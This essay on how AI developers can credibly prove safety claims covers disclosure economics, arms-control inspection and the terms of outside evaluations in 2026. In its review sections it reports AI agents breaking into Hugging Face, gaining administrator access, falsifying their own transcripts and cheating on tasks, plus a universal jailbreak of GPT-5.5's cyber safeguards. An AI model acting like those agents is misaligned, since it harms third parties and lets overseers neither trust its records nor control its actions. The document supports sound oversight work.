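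Control over the report can destroy this signal as well. If each company could make four in five bad findings look clean, the one with the false claim would gain about $3 million on average from a review, so both would invite the reviewer. The signal also depends on the company knowing the truth. A developer that wrongly believes its safety claim will also invite the reviewer, so an invitation is better evidence that the developer believes the claim than that the claim is true.

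### Why silence need not mean guilt

When a developer publishes nothing, people may conclude that its results were bad, since good ones would have been worth showing. Economists call a precise version of this argument unravelling. Grossman illustrates it with a seller who can't lie about how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. If the seller says the box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty.

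Suppose three firms have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know the three scores but not which firm has which, and each firm wants the highest rating it can get. If all three stay silent, buyers rate each at the average, 60. The best firm therefore discloses its 90. Buyers then know that the two silent firms average 45, so the middle firm discloses its 60. Only the worst firm is still silent, and buyers correctly rate it at 30. Milgrom finds the same result in a model of a salesman and a customer, where the customer assumes the worst about anything withheld and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

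The argument changes if disclosure is expensive. In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, managers publish only news above a certain threshold, and Zhu's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015) attributes that result to the cost of disclosure. Suppose that disclosing takes 20 points from each of the three firms. The best firm still discloses, because it keeps 70 points and would get only 60 if it stayed silent with the others. The middling firm stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with 40 points, less than the 45 that buyers now give a silent firm. The worst firm also stays silent. A buyer who assumed that any silent firm was the worst would underrate the middling firm by 30 points.

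This outcome depends partly on what buyers expect. If they already assumed that every silent firm was the worst, the middling firm would get 30 for silence and 40 for disclosure, so it would disclose. If disclosure cost more than 30, the firm would do better to stay silent even with buyers this suspicious.

An AI developer that discloses its evidence might reveal trade secrets to rivals and attack methods to criminals. A confidential review can reduce the loss from disclosure. If that loss fell from 20 to 10, the middling firm would keep 50 by disclosing, compared with 45 by staying silent, so only the worst firm would stay silent. Silence is therefore more suspicious when a developer has turned down a secure way to have its claim checked with little loss.

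Unravelling also requires disclosures to be truthful. Milgrom's salesman can conceal data but can't misreport them, perhaps because customers can see a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. Grossman shows that this condition can be hard to meet outside simple cases such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers in detail, but the patient might need four years of medical training to understand it. He could instead call himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that statement is too vague for anyone to verify. AI safety claims have both problems, since outsiders often need expertise to interpret the detailed ones, and the short ones are too vague to verify.

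Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* pairs Verrecchia's model with a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which a firm may have nothing to disclose. A firm with bad news can then stay silent and look like a firm with no news. Suppose readers of a safety claim think there is a 50% chance that the company commissioned the independent reviewer from the first example, and they know the company would publish only a clean report. If no report appears, their belief in the claim should fall from 60% to about 48%. If they knew the review had taken place, it should fall to about 10%. Announcing a review at the start therefore helps readers interpret a developer's later silence.

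The uncertainty is real for AI developers, which sometimes don't know what their own records contain. Until Anthropic noticed its own models' break-ins, readers could not use its silence about them to infer what it was trying to hide.

Readers of a system card cannot verify that the developer has reported all its findings. Milgrom acknowledges that his main model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of findings, and shows that the seller may then report the best ones. A sensible buyer assumes that the unreported findings are no better than the worst of those reported. If a developer ran 200 tests and published its ten best results, a reader who knew this could infer that the other 190 were no better than the worst of the ten, but not how bad they were. A reader who did not know how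 many tests the developer had run could be badly misled.

Finally, someone has to reward the firms that disclose good news. Grossman's argument depends on some event after the sale that rewards sellers according to their true quality. Many of the people an unsafe model could harm are not the developer's customers, and the customers may care more about price or speed than safety. If customers buy from a silent developer on the same terms as from an open one, the open developer gets nothing in return for disclosing.

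### Inspection that reveals too much

Governments face the same conflict between proof and secrecy when they negotiate limits on weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states pay for arms races when a treaty could leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't be the whole answer, because a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who look closely enough to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

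In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. A deal without inspections can hold if

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda G-k$$

Here k is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is how much better off the arming state is with new weapons than if the other side catches and punishes it. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming or fighting, and δ discounts payoffs that arrive a period later. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the most the monitoring state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that it discovers the cheating and withdraws the offer.

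The inequality implies a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Monitoring need not be perfect, because a state that benefits well from the deal won't risk losing it for a small chance of cheating successfully. If monitoring needs the inspected state's cooperation, there is also a maximum, which they call the security requirement. Beyond that level, the monitoring state learns so much of military value that it would rather exploit its advantage than keep the agreement.

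- If a state can see enough with its own satellites, spies and press reports, it can make a deal without inspections.
- If it can't, a deal is possible when the openness needed to deter cheating is no greater than the openness the other side can safely allow.
- If the openness needed is greater than that, no deal is possible, although both sides would gain from one that worked.

Coe and Vaynman find historical examples of each outcome. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide. They did not limit aircraft, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared it was. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United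 States had earlier proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but its officials concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Iraq is the most direct example of how a refusal of inspection can be misread. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. That office had concealed the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam from assassination and coups. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide.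 Their suspicion was understandable, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, but it was wrong and contributed to the 2003 war.

### How far the comparison holds for companies

How severe the trade-off is depends on what other secrets inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with the thing to be inspected, and the idea applies well to AI. A model's answers to a fixed set of questions reveal little about how the developer trained it, so a reviewer can check some claims about behaviour with little risk. But a rival could also learn how to train a model from the records that would show whether training rewarded subversion. Outsiders can do some testing of publicly sold products without any inspection, much as the Admiralty could count battleships, but they can't do this for a model that the developer uses only internally.

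AI companies can be inspected by an organization that doesn't compete with them, which states usually can't. METR, for example, doesn't sell a model that would benefit from OpenAI's methods. Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar solution for states, in which a third party receives full access and reveals only whether the inspected state is complying. They warn that this fails if one side doubts the monitor's impartiality or if an adversary can extract information from the monitor. AI evaluators face similar problems because they depend on developers for access and may later work for a rival. Brundage and colleagues propose a compulsory waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, which would reduce both risks but not remove them.

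Law also protects companies better than states. A court can punish an evaluator who gives away a trade secret, whereas no court could reliably have stopped the United States from using what inspectors learned in Iraq. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already show sensitive information, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers and hackers hired to test their security. A training recipe may be more valuable than anything these outsiders usually see, but the existing arrangements make it hard to argue that no terms could make sharing it safe enough.

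In other respects AI is harder to inspect than weapons. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that arms control offers only limited guidance because AI models are opaque, change rapidly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, concludes that verification must be continuous. This worsens the trade-off between credibility and secrecy, because a reviewer who returns for every new model sees more of the developer's methods than a single visit would reveal.

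The model also assumes that both sides would benefit from a deal that worked. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that adversaries must be open to an agreement before the technical problem of verifying it matters. A developer that knows its safety claim is false has no interest in an accurate inspection, however well the inspector guards the developer's secrets. The people who object to inspection may also be protecting something other than the company. Soviet political leaders eventually decided that their military resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A chief executive might reach the same conclusion about a department that calls its incident records too sensitive to show.

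Developers face nearly the same dilemma when the inspector comes from a rival country. Dong writes that Beijing can't separate an evaluation system built on closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them, and that Washington is little reassured by a safety pledge that outsiders can't verify. An American evaluator that OpenAI trusts would do little to convince a sceptic in Beijing, but OpenAI could hardly give a Chinese government laboratory the same access without worrying about what else the laboratory would learn.

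## What outside reviews in 2026 saw, and what was withheld

Outside evaluators finished at least four reviews in 2026 that show how developers handle the conflict between proving their safety claims and keeping secrets. In each review, the developer let the evaluators see material that the public could not, but the evaluators still had to leave something important unchecked.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the public got | What stayed unchecked |
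|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (May) | Models and confidential information from four developers | A report from which each company could redact its own information | Aspects of training that METR could not ask about |
| Hugging Face investigation (July and August) | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and most of their messages | A long report that marks important redactions | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its fixes |
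| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI (July and August) | Source code, internal documents and some staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report, with no independent right to disclose redactions | Whether OpenAI's fixes worked |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 (April) | The model's safeguards before their final update | An account of how testers got past them | The safeguards in their final form |

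### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, released in May 2026, covered the risk of humans losing control of AI systems at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities and controls. It also prepared a private report for each company. METR wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that this depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

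The METR staff member who ran the project was less satisfied, and explained why on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk, so it worked out the argument it expected to make, then wrote questions to gather the information that argument needed. It asked whether the companies' models had an architecture that let them reason in something other than readable English, and all four companies said theirs did not. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

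A questionnaire like this works best for problems that the evaluator already suspects and the company already knows about. If an evaluator had asked Anthropic in early July whether its models had broken into other companies, Anthropic could have honestly given a wrong answer, because it had not yet noticed the break-ins.

METR's contacts at each company also passed the company's answers to their superiors, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received what the author calls a "Very Official Response". Legal review may well have made the answers more accurate, but it would probably remove an engineer's hunch about which safeguard is likely to fail. Investigators often need such hunches to know where to look.

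Because the companies could redact anything they had shared, for months only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all of the evidence. Once the redactions were finished and the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations and framings that the group had not thought of, but METR had long since chosen its questions. Secrecy was more extreme in METR's first embedded red-teaming exercise, in which an outsider works inside a company and attacks its defences. Only one METR employee knew how the exercise was going, and for three weeks he had to keep it from his own manager in their regular meetings. This secrecy protects the developer, but it also prevents evaluators from consulting the colleagues who would normally catch their mistakes.

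Reviewing an argument that the company has already written avoids some of these difficulties. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. METR published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how the reviewers' opinions had changed without seeing all the evidence behind the change. It promised another update if Anthropic's public changes materially affected its opinions.

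### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research staff member investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms they worked under.

They and OpenAI settled on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a useful question, because many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the agreement left out three other topics that METR had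 proposed:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could address it.

OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were outside the scope too.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators concentrated on the last week, and almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed dates included the alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff let the test continue, but the investigators had no mandate to judge whether the staff had handled it well. OpenAI told them it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to its package server that day, and they had no mandate to check that either.

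The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the data or how much was missing.

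On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying it would need much more time to collect everything. It also invited them back for 5 and 6 August, when it explained that it had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators then tested how much this selection had missed. They took 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and for only three of these did they find the agent that wrote the message in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

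OpenAI then used a simple search for agents that had used the message board to collect about 1,200 transcripts. The investigators repeated their test on a third visit on 15 and 16 August. They traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and probably identified the author of six more. They estimated that they now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

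On the third visit, the reviewers learned from the additional data that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, recording a different command from the one they had run. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, though every case they saw was a small test. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the public report would have covered a minority of the relevant activity and would not have mentioned the falsified transcripts.

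Even after the third visit, the investigators still depended on OpenAI. They could request data but could not take it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this.

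Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators also relied on agents running an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. Another company's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would presumably have had to let its transcripts pass through a rival's servers.

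OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe the redactions, and stated on the first page that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers therefore knew roughly what kind of information was missing and whether the investigators thought it mattered.

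OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the same day. The report says that METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour, that their work informed OpenAI's analysis, and that outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. METR and Redwood had not seen the report before it came out, and confirming it was not part of their task. Their investigation supports what OpenAI wrote about the agents' actions much more than what OpenAI wrote about its own response.

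Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive for OpenAI to call the work independent. One commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for demanding such terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

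### The monitoring pilot

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also each had one researcher at OpenAI for a separate review of the internal system that monitors the company's own agents. Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

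These conditions addressed OpenAI's fear of losing trade secrets while still giving the researchers access to the code. But OpenAI controlled what they could publish more tightly than in the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent. They said they had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report.

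OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details private, because a full list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help people evade it. It is harder to see how this justifies stopping evaluators from revealing that a redaction exists. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed two findings from this summary" would show readers how complete the summary was while giving attackers almost no information. OpenAI had accepted similar statements from the same two organisations in the Hugging Face report that same summer.

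The summary did include bad news, since METR and Redwood reported finding new vulnerabilities. Readers can be fairly confident that these were real, because OpenAI had strong reason to dispute a false one, but they can't assume that the published vulnerabilities were the worst.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. This is a little stronger than an ordinary assurance, because the evaluators knew exactly what needed fixing and might return to check, but they had not verified the fixes. They had examined the system on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the system described in the summary had already changed by October. OpenAI said that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards and would shape its future work with outside evaluators.

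### The test of GPT-5.5's safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found it to be the most capable model in the world at individual cyber tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still offered a version to the general public, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous cyber requests from users it had not vetted. The safety of the release therefore depended heavily on those safeguards, which OpenAI called its strongest to date in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

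The institute also tested the safeguards. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's refusals on many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then made several updates, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

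OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. This is reassuring about attacks that testers had already found, but much less so about new ones. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts.

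This gap could have appeared even if OpenAI hid nothing. A technical fault shortly before a release can leave the public as uninformed as a deliberate refusal, if the developer is free to release the model anyway. A short delay might have helped a good deal. If the institute's experts had broken the final version in another six hours, OpenAI would have known that its fix had failed. Failing to break it in that time would have been only weak evidence that the safeguards worked, but better than no independent test of the final version.

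### Why evaluators hold back

In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators' right to describe gaps in the evidence seems to have helped them get more of it. OpenAI invited them back twice, each time after they had drafted a report that pointed out what was missing. A company has a good reason to supply missing data if it knows a report will otherwise describe its data as incomplete. OpenAI has not said that this was its reason, however, and the investigators praised its willingness to share data.

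The investigators feared discouraging developers from inviting evaluators, and this influenced how they drafted and edited the report. Wijk and colleagues added that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies.

This is a fairly mild and unusually candid form of self-censorship, and METR's own interests are not the only reason for it. If a harsh report led developers to stop inviting investigators, the public could learn less about the next incident. METR accepts no payment from companies for such assessments, though it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth. Access is probably a greater source of pressure than money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

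Readers can't easily correct for this, because softened sentences aren't marked the way redactions can be. The investigators sent OpenAI six drafts between 1 and 21 August, and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. Some of those changes must have improved the report, since OpenAI's staff could correct things the investigators had misunderstood. But without the drafts, outsiders can't tell which changes corrected mistakes and which softened accurate criticism. The pressure is also more likely to affect how alarming a finding sounds, or which questions an evaluator insists on asking, than a figure such as the number of agents that took part.

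One of the investigators was more outspoken in a personal post that week, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot, possibly the last. The investigator stressed that these opinions did not represent their employer or colleagues. People write more freely for themselves than in a joint report, so the difference in tone does not prove that the report held anything back. But someone who read only the report would have missed how worried at least one investigator was.

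The investigators' admission is a reason to trust them more, since few readers would have noticed if they had left it out. Evaluators who depend on the same access but don't mention the pressure deserve no more credit than they do. A legal right to investigate would reduce that pressure, because evaluators would no longer need a developer's invitation. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would reduce it only partly, since each developer hires its own auditor and could replace one it found too critical. The European Commission avoids that problem because it can appoint experts itself.

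OpenAI and Anthropic say evaluators already have more freedom than their critics suggest. The Hugging Face report fits OpenAI's stated practice of letting evaluators disclose major redactions, but the monitoring pilot does not. OpenAI might answer that it never meant the pilot to produce a full public account. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. METR's two published versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report are consistent with that claim, but they can't show how Anthropic would treat a much more damaging verdict. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers one of the agreements that OpenAI signed with evaluators in November, and describes a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work.

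## The terms on which evaluators work inside companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Reuters reports that he wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to give evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and TheZvi.

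This kind of access matters because employees learn things they didn't ask about. A safety researcher might read a worried message on Slack, a workplace messaging tool, or hear at lunch that a monitor has been broken for a week. In the summer's reviews at OpenAI, the evaluators mostly saw what their agreements covered or what OpenAI's staff found for them.

A few days after Altman's promise, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". It also said that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. These terms were already narrower than Altman's promise, because employees don't usually negotiate in advance which problems they may notice.

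On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives three of its minimum conditions:

- frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator;
- the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them;
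- it should accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

The letter also called for evaluators to have control over their own findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. By October it had more than 200 signatures.

At the end of September, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not specify how the reviews should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company could comply with it through almost any outside assessment, including one that meets none of the conditions in the letter.

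### Money and other business

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Faculty's work will include attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, checking whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

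A fixed fee would satisfy the letter's condition on payment because it wouldn't depend on the findings. Accenture would still have a reason to want the contract renewed, but it could easily survive losing it. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's reported annual revenue of about $70 billion.

The condition on other business is harder to meet. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments use AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Accenture knows how customers use the technology. But Accenture could also lose sales if a report frightened those customers away from Claude.

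METR pays for its own work and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could make an evaluator more lenient toward a developer even if the developer pays it nothing. They are also hard to avoid because the field is small, and many of the people qualified to examine frontier models have worked, studied or lived with people who build them.

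### The October negotiations

Before the pledges, a developer could require approval of everything an evaluator published about its model. In June, METR (2026) noted at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

Reuters reported that on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Both companies disputed this, though Anthropic did want to approve reports from new firms. Anthropic's position had shifted with some evaluators by 8 October, according to one person familiar with the talks.

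On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access to its internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic was also developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier would study narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge publicly. The top tier would add employee-like access.

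UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR was then the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic had introduced Faculty in September as having access "comparable to an employee's", but a month later it described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early and more limited.

OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November. Besides Apollo Research and METR, it chose Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's own safety tests, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

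| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings without approval, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | A narrow scope | Only what Anthropic approves |
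| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Models and records from that run | Its findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and results, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
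| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models in training | Access tied to monitoring and debugging training runs | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

TheZvi observes that Goodfire's role resembles contract work more than an audit. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check. TheZvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A purchase would have ended Goodfire's independence under the letter's first condition.

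### Choosing the questions

Agreeing on a scope protects a developer from an open-ended search and gives the evaluator a job it can finish. The six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI for four months couldn't examine everything there even if the company let them. But the scope also determines which problems an evaluator could find.

METR's agreement with OpenAI gives the evaluator freedom within a limited scope. It covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks and can also teach it to cheat. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, so it could find a problem that nobody at OpenAI suspected. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. If METR finds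 that the largest run taught a model to deceive its monitors, it may be unable to establish whether other runs did the same.

TheZvi complains that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might come across relevant evidence, since it can see behaviour that the monitors flagged, but its role does not include judging whether staff responded properly. That was one of the main questions left open after the Hugging Face incident.

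### Systems, devices and visitors from rivals

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The distinction is sensible, but Apollo will find it hard to enforce because an evaluator who hasn't seen a file can't easily tell whether the company withheld it for security reasons or because it was embarrassing.

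Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because METR's staff may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding them could matter for safety, because monitors that rely on reading a model's reasoning can fail if its architecture lets it reason in something other than readable text.

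The companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder for secrets to pass between companies, but would also prevent an evaluator from noticing that one company lacks a safeguard its competitor has. The rule would also require more evaluation organisations, which might address a concern of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of them. In the short run, there may not be enough qualified people.

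Neither company seems to have imposed such a ban on whole organisations. METR has agreements with both, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other developers. METR instead restricts what information each of its staff can see. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small internal group may see. At Anthropic, the embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who are working with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic without forcing METR to choose one client, though it again isolates the team from its colleagues.

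A developer may also insist that evaluators use company devices and have an escort, as OpenAI did in the summer monitoring pilot. The case for company devices is strong. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reasonably worry about having its training records on an evaluator's own laptop.

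An escort is there mainly to stop the evaluator from taking or seeing something they shouldn't, and adds little protection against outside hackers. But the escort also learns which problems the evaluator suspects and hears what employees say. Few engineers would criticise their manager's decisions in front of a colleague who might repeat what they said. METR's proposal for private interviews would let them speak without an escort listening. Company devices can create a similar problem if the developer logs what evaluators search for, but a contract could forbid this logging and still require the devices.

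### Talking to employees

Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest people. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

The rule gives OpenAI a chance to stop an employee from revealing something unrelated to the assessment. But an employee who thinks management is ignoring a danger also has to let the company know before explaining it to Apollo. Some would decide not to speak to Apollo, even if OpenAI had no intention of punishing them. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

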